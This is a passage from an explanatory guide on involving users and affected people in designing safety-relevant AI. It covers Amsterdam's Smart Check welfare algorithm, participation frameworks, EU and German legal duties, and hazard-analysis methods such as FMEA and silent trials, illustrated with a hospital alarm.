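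Language models imitate people less well when given only a demographic label. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) asked models to answer as members of particular demographic groups. The answers often resembled what outsiders imagined a group would say more than what its members said, and they varied too little. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may imitate people better.

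Even a language model that imitated participants better would lack local information that nobody had given it, such as the fact that one nurse covers twenty beds at night on this ward. Its output might well include textbook facts, such as that some heart drugs prevent a fast pulse. Simulated participants are therefore useful for rehearsing an interview or suggesting hazards to investigate, as long as the team then asks real people. They cannot share a decision, because a simulated patient has nothing at stake and cannot hold the hospital to a promise.

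### How much participants can decide

Choosing the right people achieves little if they can't decide anything that matters to them. The best-known scale of participants' power is an eight-rung ladder by Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst. She published it in 1969 in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a paper about federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods.

The lowest two rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, are not participation in her view. A hospital would be on the therapy rung if it treated a nurse's objection to the alarm as a problem with the nurse. Next come informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people may be heard but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Placation might mean giving one former patient a seat on a committee where ten managers can outvote her. The top three rungs are partnership, delegated power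 and citizen control. In a partnership, the hospital could not change the agreed plan by itself. With delegated power, a panel of patients and nurses would have the final say on part of the programme, such as the heart ward. Under citizen control, the panel would run the whole programme. Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) use the ladder in *Power and Public Participation in AI* to examine how much power the public gets over AI.

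*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* uses a shorter scale with four modes, which is easier to apply to a single project.

| Mode | What participants do | Example with the hospital alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences, which the developers interpret | Nurses rank three alarm tones |
| Include | Discuss options that the developers have defined | Nurses and former patients debate two sensitivity settings |
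| Collaborate | Help create the options | They write new alert rules with the vendor, and the hospital chooses among them |
| Own | Shape the process and decide its outcome | They decide what the ward's problem is, how to study it and whether an alarm is the answer |

Unlike a ladder, the four modes do not imply that higher is always better. Asking nurses to rank alarm tones is a good use of consultation, but it becomes a problem if the hospital then announces that they helped to design the alarm. One project can use different modes for different decisions, so a team should record the mode for each decision instead of giving the project a single grade.

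When the review applied this scale to its 80 projects in 2023, most ranked near the bottom. All 80 let people shape the user interface. Only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them influence the model, for example by choosing what data it used or how high a score should trigger a decision. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 asked only once.

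Participants could not rule out AI in any of the 80 papers. This finding is partly a result of the sampling, since the researchers looked for papers about designing an AI system. If a community had talked a research group out of building one, there would probably have been no such paper to find. Even so, several practitioners said they could discuss with stakeholders how to deploy AI, but not whether to deploy it.

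*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a newer collection of 131 participatory AI projects that looks far more encouraging. People helped define the problem in 85 projects, and took part in governance in 72 and evaluation in 57. Communities led 39 of the projects, while only six were public consultations.

Comparing these figures with those from 2023 does not show that participants have gained power, because Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for stakeholders to influence decisions. Projects that had merely tested a product on users were excluded, which removes much of what the earlier review counted. The atlas also relies mainly on English- and German-language sources, and Mushkani warns that it is not a census. A documented way to influence decisions does not prove that anyone's advice changed anything. The atlas is more useful as a source of precedents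 for a team whose managers say that nobody lets the public help define the problem. It has the fewest examples of participation in core technical work, with 16 projects involving stakeholders in model training and nine in model development.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, which caseworkers were already doing by hand. Investigators could demand bank records or turn up at an applicant's home, and more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right about them more often.

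The city took the plan to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council could advise the city with or without being asked, but it could not block anything. In late 2021, city staff explained the algorithm's purpose, data and bias tests and answered questions. Two more meetings followed, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

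openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, lists the council's reasons. Members thought that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. They objected to the lack of democratic control, and they considered it disproportionate to process so many people's data to catch a few. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. Smart Check was also meant to find honest errors, so that figure understates what the city was looking for, but the objection was about privacy and would have stood at 6% as well.

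The city removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, then continued with the project. The council had changed the design but could not change the decision it cared about most. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have backed the idea, because there was "too much emotion in that group". He may be right, but the council's criticisms of the plan could still be valid.

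Elected politicians had little say either. City council members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. This weakens the argument that welfare offices need no further participation because voters already control them.

Amsterdam officials had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives test results for the first version of the model. It wrongly flagged 13.7% of all Dutch applicants and 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, which looks unfair to the non-Dutch. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, which looks unfair to the Dutch. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, reducing one gap tends to widen the other. The city chose to equalise the first measure, so that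 both groups would face needless investigations at similar rates. That choice is defensible, but a panel of applicants could have made it instead.

In the city's trial on recent applications, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team reweighted the cases in the training data, and most of that gap disappeared. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and staff checked the ones it flagged.

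Accounts of the pilot conflict. The city's research site reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original bias. The Lighthouse account seems more reliable because its journalists published their data and code, though they depended on the city for the underlying figures. They also thought the city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the score at which the model flagged someone, but there was no such easy fix for the new bias.

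In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, stopped Smart Check because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The elected council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

The city's research site calls citizen participation "crucial" in the development of Smart Check. Participation improved the list of variables, but 20 months passed between the Participation Council's advice to stop and the alderman's decision, and the pilot's results seem to have influenced him more than the advice did. Those results only partly confirmed the council's warning of discrimination. Its specific worry was age, and nobody seems to have predicted that a model corrected for bias against migrants would become biased against Dutch nationals.

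If the council had been able to veto the project in March 2022, applicants would have been spared the pilot. But the city might also never have compared the model with its own caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. When the city abandoned Smart Check, it went back to those caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always maintained that the old process was discriminatory. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

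## Using existing frameworks and meeting legal duties

While Smart Check was failing, Amsterdam tried a published participation method on another project, "scan bikes" that use image recognition in public spaces. Many such methods exist, so a team rarely has to invent its own. None of them is legally binding, and the law requires much less participation than they recommend.

### Designing around users and values

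ISO 9241-210 is the international standard for human-centred design, which means designing a system around its users and the conditions they work in. After planning the work, the team studies the users, their tasks and their surroundings. It writes down what the users need, produces a design and evaluates it against those needs. If the design falls short, the team goes back to whichever step went wrong. For the hospital alarm, a designer would observe the ward at night, where one nurse covers twenty beds. A test in a meeting room with one nurse and one simulated patient could easily miss the effect of that workload.

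The standard calls for user involvement throughout, but lets the developer decide how much say users get. It also mentions other stakeholders, but most of its activities concern use, so a patient who never touches the alarm can be left out. The cycle ends when the design meets the requirements, and includes no step for deciding whether the system should exist. The standard also does not cover health and safety in detail, so a team building safety-relevant AI needs a separate hazard analysis.

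In value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others developed from the 1990s, a team involves indirect stakeholders from the start. These are people who don't use the system but are affected by it. The team carries out three investigations and repeats them as it learns more. In the conceptual investigation, it works out whom the system affects and which of their values are at stake, such as privacy or safety. In the empirical investigation, it questions and observes those people. In the technical investigation, it examines how particular features support or undermine the values.

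Samaritans could have used all three investigations on Radar. In the conceptual investigation, it would have listed the people whose posts Radar scanned, and in the empirical one it would have asked them about Radar. The technical investigation might have shown that Radar kept subscribers' alerts private but notified them when somebody else was vulnerable. This is easy to see in hindsight, but the method does begin by identifying the people affected, including those Samaritans left out.

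Value sensitive design is less helpful when values conflict. If nurses want fewer alarms and patients want more sensitive ones, the method reveals the conflict, but the designer still has to settle it. Critics have long complained that the method lacks an ethical theory for deciding which values should take priority.

### Starting from people's rights

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, wrote its stakeholder engagement process for the public sector. A team first outlines the project and identifies the people it affects, with particular attention to the most vulnerable. Team members then consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice. For example, the alarm's engineers would acknowledge at this stage if none of them had ever worked a night shift or spent a night in hospital. Next, the team decides whether to inform people, consult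 them, work with them as partners or empower them to decide, and chooses suitable methods. The team then assesses the system's impact on stakeholders and revisits the assessment during development and use.

A team can follow this process and still choose only to inform people. But it has to write that choice down, which at least makes it harder to later describe a briefing as a partnership.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has a related method called HUDERIA for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's AI committee adopted this non-binding method in 2024. An organisation first examines the setting in which it would use the system, including whether AI is a suitable solution. It then engages stakeholders, assesses possible harms and plans how to prevent or repair them.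 It judges each harm by its severity, reversibility and likelihood, and by how many people it would affect.

HUDERIA would make the hospital consider how bad a missed emergency would be. It is less likely to reveal that the alarm stays silent for patients on one heart drug, because finding that takes someone who understands both the drug and the alarm. The hospital also still decides how severe each harm is, and patients may disagree with its ranking.

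### The Framework for Meaningful Engagement and its pilots

*Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside, is probably the best place to start for a team that wants practical help running the engagement itself. Over 300 people and groups contributed to it.

An organisation using the framework first agrees on a purpose that serves more than its own interests. It then designs the process in four steps: identifying worries and limits, deciding when to engage, deciding whom to engage, and choosing methods. It must announce beforehand anything it cannot change, so that people can decline to take part.

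The remaining five phases of the framework cover what happens to the input. First, the organisation wins support from the departments that would have to act. Second, it analyses the findings and decides which to accept. Third, it tells participants what it changed and explains what it did not. Fourth, it listens to their reaction and reflects again before deployment. Finally, it evaluates the whole exercise with them. A busy team will want to skip the fourth phase, but it could matter a lot. For example, if the vendor reports that it has added a warning to the alarm's screen, a nurse can reply that nobody looks at the screen at night.

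ECNL and SocietyInside also want engineers to meet participants directly, instead of leaving this to public policy staff. Lindsey Andersen of the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility says in the framework that companies sometimes never report back to civil society groups because the people who ran the engagement are not on the product team and don't find out what happened themselves.

Some of the framework's tools should be used with care. Its map of stakeholders by impact and influence gives "elderly communities" as an example of people with low impact and low influence, because they may know little about AI. A hospital that copied this example would neglect many of the patients its alarm monitors. The framework's list of questions works better here, because one question is who cannot easily avoid being affected.

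ECNL and SocietyInside also suggest that companies with a lot of feedback use software to sort comments by mood or theme. This is a reasonable way to find common complaints, but it could easily miss the one remark about a heart drug. They do say that in-depth work with trusted partners should come first.

ECNL tested the framework on two projects in 2023 and 2024. In one, the chat platform Discord was building machine learning models to flag abuse and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. ECNL joined at the design stage and worked with the engineers, with support from Discord's chief legal officer. It concluded that starting early had let its input influence several product areas. The disadvantage was having less concrete information about the products to share with participants.

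There is little published evidence of change at Discord. The framework doesn't name any feature that changed because of a teenager's advice, and at the end of the pilot Discord said it was committed to using the feedback and reporting on product changes. ECNL points out that it never intended the pilot as an audit.

In Amsterdam's pilot, a citizen panel recommended putting lights and recognisable stickers on the scan bikes, and the city did so. This small change helps passers-by, who are affected non-users, notice that a bike is scanning the street. Residents also valued knowing how much influence they had. But lights and stickers do not settle whether the city should scan its streets at all, the kind of question that had mattered most to the Participation Council in the Smart Check case. ECNL helped run both pilots it describes, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

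### Deciding whether to build

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their partners created the Situate AI Guidebook with leaders, developers and frontline workers at four US public agencies, and with three community advocacy groups. The guidebook is a set of questions for an agency to discuss when somebody proposes an AI system, before development starts. The questions cover the system's goals and intended use, social and legal issues, the limits of the data and the model, and whether the agency can govern the system properly.

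The questions about data might have helped Amsterdam. Its caseworkers had biases of their own, so someone needed to ask what a model could learn from their past decisions. Asking caseworkers and welfare applicants in 2019 would have cost far less than building Smart Check.

The guidebook does not specify who makes the final decision if participants still disagree after the discussion, so an agency's leaders can hear every objection and go ahead anyway. Staff and advocates helped choose its questions, which is a good sign, but this is not evidence that agencies using it make better decisions.

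The Scandinavian proposal of 2025 would involve people in a system's conception, training, deployment and later changes. Elmqvist and colleagues apply five principles of participatory design to four problems that AI creates for human agency and democracy. A central idea of participatory design is mutual learning, in which designers learn how people work while those people learn what the technology could do. Another is to explore alternatives instead of perfecting a single design, which on the hospital ward might mean considering a second nurse at night as well as a better alarm.

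Elmqvist and colleagues mostly limit their proposal to systems that developers adapt from general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks. They argue that no community process can overcome the scale of training such a model or the cost, which can exceed a billion dollars. This is realistic, but it means that participants may be able to change how a crisis chatbot responds in their town and still be unable to fix the faults it inherits from the underlying model. They raise questions about who should govern that model but don't claim to resolve them.

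The proposal also cites an encouraging example to show that participation doesn't have to stay small. Nekoto and others built machine translation for over 30 African languages with help from contributors who had no formal training. The proposal's own five case studies come from schools, creative work, online knowledge, farming and manufacturing, so they may be a poor guide to medicine or welfare, where a mistake by a participant or a developer can do serious harm.

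A Canadian proposal gives communities the most formal power. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes five phases, from framing the problem to maintaining the system, in which citizens, specialists and developers decide together. Communities would have veto rights along the way. The researchers developed the idea in four three-hour workshops in Montréal, where participants consistently argued that decisions should be made by the people who bear the consequences. The 20 participants were nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five civil society advocates, so most were speaking on behalf of other people. The proposal still needs a trial in which a community uses its veto.

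### Comparing the frameworks

| Framework | Who takes part | When | Influence | Can the project stop? | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9241-210 | Mainly users | Throughout design | Developer decides | No specific step | Not in detail |
| Value sensitive design | Users and affected non-users | Throughout design | Designer weighs their values | Possible, but no specific step | As threats to values |
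| Turing Institute process | Affected people, especially vulnerable ones | Planning to use | Team chooses, from informing to empowering | Possible after the impact assessment | As social and ethical impacts |
| HUDERIA | Affected people and other stakeholders | Before and during use | Organisation decides | Yes, if AI is unsuitable | As harms to rights |
| Framework for Meaningful Engagement | Affected people, marginalised groups first | First idea to use | Organisation decides and explains | Yes, if the findings undermine the idea | As misuse and harms to rights |
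| Situate AI Guidebook | Agency staff, with community advocates | Before development | Agency decides after discussion | Yes, this is its main purpose | As social, legal and data problems |
| Scandinavian proposal | Users and people who live with the consequences | Conception to later changes | Shared decisions | Implied by a say in conception | Not its main subject |
| *Co-Producing AI* | Citizens, specialists and developers | Framing to maintenance | Joint decisions | Yes, by community veto | In a shared list of risks |

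None of these frameworks was made only for safety-relevant AI. HUDERIA and the Situate AI Guidebook come closest, since both deal with public decisions that can seriously harm people, such as those in child welfare. Designers have used human-centred and value sensitive design for decades, which shows that teams can follow them, but not that the resulting systems are safer. There is hardly any evidence either way for the newer frameworks.

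A team can combine these frameworks. The hospital could discuss the Situate questions before it signs a contract, and use value sensitive design to make sure patients are on its list. It could then follow the ISO cycle on the ward at night, and use ECNL's last phases to report back. It would still have to decide for itself who can cancel the order, because only the Canadian proposal gives that power to people outside the organisation, and no hospital has to adopt it.

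### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Some fall on deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as a hospital or a welfare office. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

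The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on welfare benefits. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. High-risk systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. As of December 2026, none of the duties below from Articles 26 and 27 is in force.

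Under Article 27, certain deployers must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists the required contents: how, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it will probably affect, what could harm them, how humans will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to a national regulator.

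An official could complete all of this without speaking to anyone the system affects. The Act mentions involving them only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at its start, which create no duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, including representatives of affected groups. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European human rights institutions, calls such engagement essential, and *Proposing PaFRIA* offers a participatory way to carry out the assessment.

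European data protection law is a little stronger and already applies. An organisation that has to assess the privacy risks of processing people's data must, "where appropriate", seek the views of those people or their representatives. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of that privacy assessment in the Article 27 assessment. A welfare office could therefore consult applicants once and use the results in both assessments, as long as it also asks about harms unrelated to privacy, such as losing a month's income.

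Two other duties require only that people be informed. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or support decisions about people have to tell those people that they are subject to the system. Neither duty requires anyone to consider how people respond. Informing people in this way is the lowest rung of tokenism on Arnstein's ladder.

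These rules would treat Smart Check, Samaritans Radar and the hospital alarm very differently. A new Smart Check would probably need an Article 27 assessment, and applicants would have a right to know about it. Radar would probably not count as high-risk. The alarm almost certainly would, but as a medical device rather than an Annex III use, so the hospital would not have to carry out an Article 27 assessment, and the duty to tell people about decisions would not cover the patients. Medical device law requires the vendor to manage the alarm's risks, but the AI Act would not require the hospital to consult patients.

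Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a system and inform the provider and the regulator if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. From August 2028, one nurse's credible report that the alarm misses patients on a heart drug could therefore oblige the hospital to switch it off. The duty could also give a nervous manager a reason not to ask the nurses. The hospital could guard against this by letting staff report faults to someone outside the project.

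The EU AI Act's most direct mention of stakeholders' participation in design is in *Article 95* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). It requires the AI Office and member states to facilitate codes of conduct on this and other matters, but developers don't have to sign them.

### Works councils in Germany

The AI Act leaves existing duties to consult workers in place (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 92*). Member states may also still adopt rules that are better for workers (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

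Germany has some of the strongest legal duties to involve employees. Its employees can elect a works council, and the Works Constitution Act requires employers to inform and consult that council when they plan to use AI. The council can bring in an outside expert, at the employer's expense, to assess the AI. The employer still makes the final decision in these consultations.

The council has much more power over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The employer needs its agreement before introducing such technology, and if they cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. German courts apply this rule whenever the technology could monitor employees, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way.

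In a private German hospital, an alarm that logs how quickly each nurse responds would probably come under this rule. The council could hold up the alarm because it logs response times, but it would have no similar right if the alarm missed patients. It might still use its bargaining position to demand a safety test. But patients have no seat on the council, so like the typists in the UTOPIA project, they would depend on how much other people's representatives considered them. Germany's many public and church-run hospitals follow separate rules on staff representation.

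The monitoring rule also has limits. A works council tried to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, but the Hamburg labour court rejected the attempt in 2024 because the employer could not see the data.

### US federal agencies and voluntary standards

In the United States, a White House memorandum from April 2025 governs how federal agencies use "high-impact" AI. ML Strategies (2025), a consultancy, explains that the term covers AI whose output is a basis for decisions about civil rights, health and safety, or access to housing, jobs and public programmes. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment and a way to appeal. The seventh is to consult end users and the public and incorporate their feedback.

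This is closer to a duty to consult than anything in the AI Act, and agencies had 365 days to show that they were following it. It is also easier to escape, because an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices, although the agency has to publish the waiver. The memorandum gives the public no veto, and it does not bind private companies that build AI for other customers. But an agency has to stop using a system if it cannot properly reduce the system's risks.

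American companies often follow the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the framework, organisations should collect and use feedback from people outside the development team, and give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes. They should also decide explicitly whether development or deployment should go ahead, though the framework does not specify who takes part in that decision.

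ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. It helps an organisation decide when to do an assessment and what to record, including foreseeable misuse. The standard is voluntary, and an organisation can follow it without giving participants any power.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What people outside the project get |
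|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Information |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Applies from December 2027 | A place in the assessment, but no right to be consulted |
| AI Act, Article 95 | Voluntary | Participation, if a developer signs a code that includes it |
| EU data protection law | Binding | A chance to give their views, "where appropriate" |
| German works council rights | Binding | Consultation on AI, and joint decisions on technology that can monitor employees |
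| US federal memorandum | Binding on federal agencies, with waivers | Consultation |
| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary | Whatever the organisation decides to offer |

A buyer can turn voluntary guidance into an obligation by putting it in a contract. The hospital could require the vendor to test the alarm with nurses on a night shift, respond within two weeks to every fault they report, and repeat the impact assessment after each major update. It could also hold back part of the price until former patients have reviewed the results. The best time to ask for these terms is before the hospital signs, while the vendor still wants the sale.

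## Finding hazards with users and affected people

A contract can require a vendor to test an alarm on a night shift, but the hospital still has to choose tests that the alarm could fail. Asking people what they think of the alarm is rarely enough. Few people can list the hazards of a machine they have never used, and people who use a machine every day often stop noticing how they work around its faults. Both groups do better with something specific to react to, such as last month's near misses or a prototype they are asked to break.

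### Watching the work

An observer on the ward can see hazards that nobody would mention in a meeting. She should visit during the worst hours, write down every interruption and workaround, and ask the staff about each one the same day. She might notice that the night nurse mutes the monitor at one bed because the patient sets it off by rolling over. Muting it could also silence a new alarm that uses the same monitor, and the nurse might not think to report a habit she is slightly ashamed of.

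Google learned how much it matters to look for hazards with users when it tried out an AI system in Thailand from late 2018. The system checked photographs of patients' eyes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. It had performed about as well as specialists in earlier tests. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, observed its use and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics.

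In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor in quality to grade. Few clinics had a room that nurses could darken for the photographs. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work, and slow internet connections held up the queue. Some nurses began discouraging patients from taking part. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) cites the Thai study as one of few real-world evaluations. These evaluations generally find that the combined performance of staff and AI improves less than tests on stored data suggest.

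Observation can also uncover work that a system needs but its designers did not plan for. In 2018 Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, which estimates emergency patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Specialist nurses watched the scores on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctors. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how these nurses had to persuade doctors to act on a score for a patient the nurses had never seen. They learned to read the patient's notes first and choose a good moment to call. If the hospital had replaced the nurses with automatic messages to save money, it would have lost this work without knowing it existed.

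### Going back over accidents and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but didn't, often because somebody stepped in. A workshop on near misses starts with a real case from the ward's records. The people who were there reconstruct, minute by minute, what each of them saw and did, and what finally made someone act. Then the team goes through the case again, imagining the new system in place, and asks what the screen would have shown at each point and whether anyone would have been looking at it.

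The most useful question to ask about a near miss is usually what prevented the harm. If a nurse caught an emergency only because she was in the room to change a drip, a new system that gives her fewer reasons to enter is a hazard, even if it works perfectly. Managers who might punish people for mistakes should not attend these discussions, or the group will discuss only the cases that make everyone look good.

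A team with no past cases can write a scenario instead. Sujan and colleagues described a 68-year-old patient with diabetes and sepsis who needed insulin through a pump. In one version a nurse made all the checks by hand, in another the pump did most of them, and in a third it adjusted the dose by itself. The researchers discussed all three versions with four patients, 13 hospital staff, five developers and four regulators.

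One patient said that many people would trust anything the National Health Service told them was okay. This is a reason not to treat patients' silence as evidence that a device is safe, since people who assume somebody else has checked it have little reason to look for faults. The interviews also distressed one patient, who needed the hospital's counselling service. The team had arranged this support in advance because memories of intensive care can be traumatic, and workshops on accidents need the same precaution.

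Scenarios can show who a system might exclude. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (*Cautious optimism*, 2025) asked 20 people in the UK about medical AI, using the example of DAISY, a prototype that helps emergency departments decide how urgently patients need care. Patients enter their symptoms on a tablet, and devices measure their temperature and blood pressure. The researchers deliberately recruited people at risk of being left out, and 17 of the 20 identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. Participants were cautiously optimistic, but all worried about some kind of harm. They said that language, disability, money and lack of technical skill could keep people from using such systems.

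These are predictions, and a sample of 20 cannot show how often such problems would occur, but the predictions are easy to test. For example, to find out whether patients with shaky hands struggle with the tablet, the hospital can ask several such patients to use it and time them.

Teams should also go back to the people who raised a concern and ask whether the proposed changes address it. Andrews, Rawsthorne and colleagues did this in *Involving psychological therapy stakeholders in responsible research* (2022), for an AI tool that would analyse transcripts of therapy sessions and give the therapist feedback. Twelve patients, carers, psychologists, trainers and managers met online three times. They raised concerns at the first workshop, criticised the design at the second, and judged at the third whether the team's proposed changes dealt with their concerns. Without that last meeting, the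 developers would have had to judge their own changes. The patients and carers already knew one of the researchers, which could have made them too polite, though the team thought it made them franker.

### The monitoring camera in Eindhoven

A recent Dutch project found a hazard much like the one in the hypothetical hospital. Researchers at the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, with a local university and the company Philips, are developing an AI camera for patients recovering from heart surgery. The camera estimates heart rate from tiny colour changes in the face and breathing rate from chest movements. A model combines these measurements to warn nurses when a patient is getting worse.

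Nurses now take these measurements by hand three times a day. The developers wanted the camera to save them that work and to catch problems between rounds. Gardenier, Cramer and van Est (2025), in *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain*, report what the project learned from consulting nurses. The project put a research nurse on the core team, held four focus groups with nurses and interviewed eight patients. Between October 2023 and March 2024, it also interviewed 11 nurses for about half an hour each.

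The nurses were mostly positive about the camera, so a survey would probably have found high acceptance. But they explained that the measurement rounds also gave them a reason to see every patient. During those visits they answered questions, comforted anxious patients, and noticed how each patient looked and talked. Several remembered correctly sensing that something was wrong with a patient whose measurements looked fine. Many feared that on a busy shift a good score on the screen would lead staff to skip patients who had not asked for anything.

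The developers had not realised this, because they had seen the rounds as a chore to remove. An accuracy test would not have revealed the hazard, since it would arise from the camera working as designed. The developers added a requirement that the hospital introduce the camera alongside a routine that keeps regular visits. One option is to show the measurements on a device that nurses carry into patients' rooms. Nurses' feedback also led the team to fit a manual shutter for privacy.

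This is good evidence that users can find a serious hazard and change a design. We don't yet know whether the new routine would protect patients. The interviews took place during calm periods, so they may have missed the nurses with the most experience of the busy shifts that caused the worry. Gardenier and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers were probably more interested in technology than their coworkers. A researcher from the camera project conducted the interviews, which may have discouraged blunt criticism.

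### Hazard analysis with a nurse in the room

Observation and workshops produce unordered worries, which engineers have several methods for working through systematically. One of the oldest is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The group lists everything the system is supposed to do. For each function, it asks how it could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next. It then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it would be to notice in time. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

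One row for the hospital alarm might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Warn the nurse when a patient is getting worse |
| Failure | The alarm stays silent |
| Cause | A heart drug keeps the patient's pulse slow, and the alarm looks for a fast one |
| Effect | The nurse assumes that all is well, and the patient may die |
| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | 3 |
| Difficulty of noticing | 9, because one nurse covers twenty beds at night |
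| Risk priority number | 10 × 3 × 9 = 270 |
| Action | Vendor adds other warning signs for patients on the drug; until then, the ward keeps its present alarm for them |
| Who and when | Vendor, by June |

Engineers working alone would probably not know about the drug, and might assume that a nurse looks in on every patient each hour. They would then rate the difficulty of noticing as 3, and the total would drop from 270 to 90. The group should therefore include someone who works nights, and should ask her for the score before the engineers suggest one.

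Multiplying the scores can put failures in the wrong order. A failure that could kill someone might score 10 × 2 × 4 = 80, while a confusing menu scores 4 × 7 × 3 = 84. A team that worked down the list by total would fix the menu first. It is safer to deal with every failure scored 9 or 10 for severity before looking at the totals. The scores are also guesses, so when a nurse and an engineer disagree widely, the team can learn more from the disagreement than from the average of their scores.

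FMEA works best when something fails to do its job. For hazards like the one in Eindhoven, where the camera works and the harm comes from how people respond, many safety engineers prefer system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines the actions people and machines use to control other parts of the system. The group asks what would happen if someone or something failed to take an action, took it when it was unsafe, took it too early or too late, or stopped too soon. Such an analysis would list "the nurse does not visit a patient whose score looks good" as a hazard in its own right.

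### Trying to make the system fail

In ordinary usability tests, people try to complete a task and often blame themselves when they can't. A better way to find hazards is to ask them to make the system fail. The hospital could give two nurses and a former patient a working prototype and an empty room, and ask them to keep the alarm silent while one of them acts out an emergency. They might swap two patients' beds without updating the record, cover a sensor with a blanket or unplug the network. The team should treat each failure as a success for the test, and the vendor's engineers should watch without defending the product.

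Such trials reveal faults quickly, but they don't show how common those faults are. A silent trial gives a better idea of that. The system runs on real patients, but staff don't see its output and treat everyone as usual. Afterwards, the team compares the system's warnings with what happened.

Suppose 40 patients get worse during a three-month silent trial. The new alarm would have caught 34 of them, while the present alarms caught 30. The team should also check which patients each alarm missed. If the present alarms caught four of the six that the new one missed, installing it would put patients like those four at greater risk, even though it would save more people overall. Nurses can then review those four records and may see at once that three of the patients were taking the same heart drug.

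Before a silent trial begins, the hospital has to decide what to do if the hidden system warns of an emergency that the staff have missed. A doctor outside the ward could check the most serious warnings and call the nurses when necessary, though the trial would then not be fully silent. A silent trial can't show how nurses would behave once they relied on the alarm. In Thailand, it might have shown that the software rejected many photographs, but not that nurses would advise patients to stay away.

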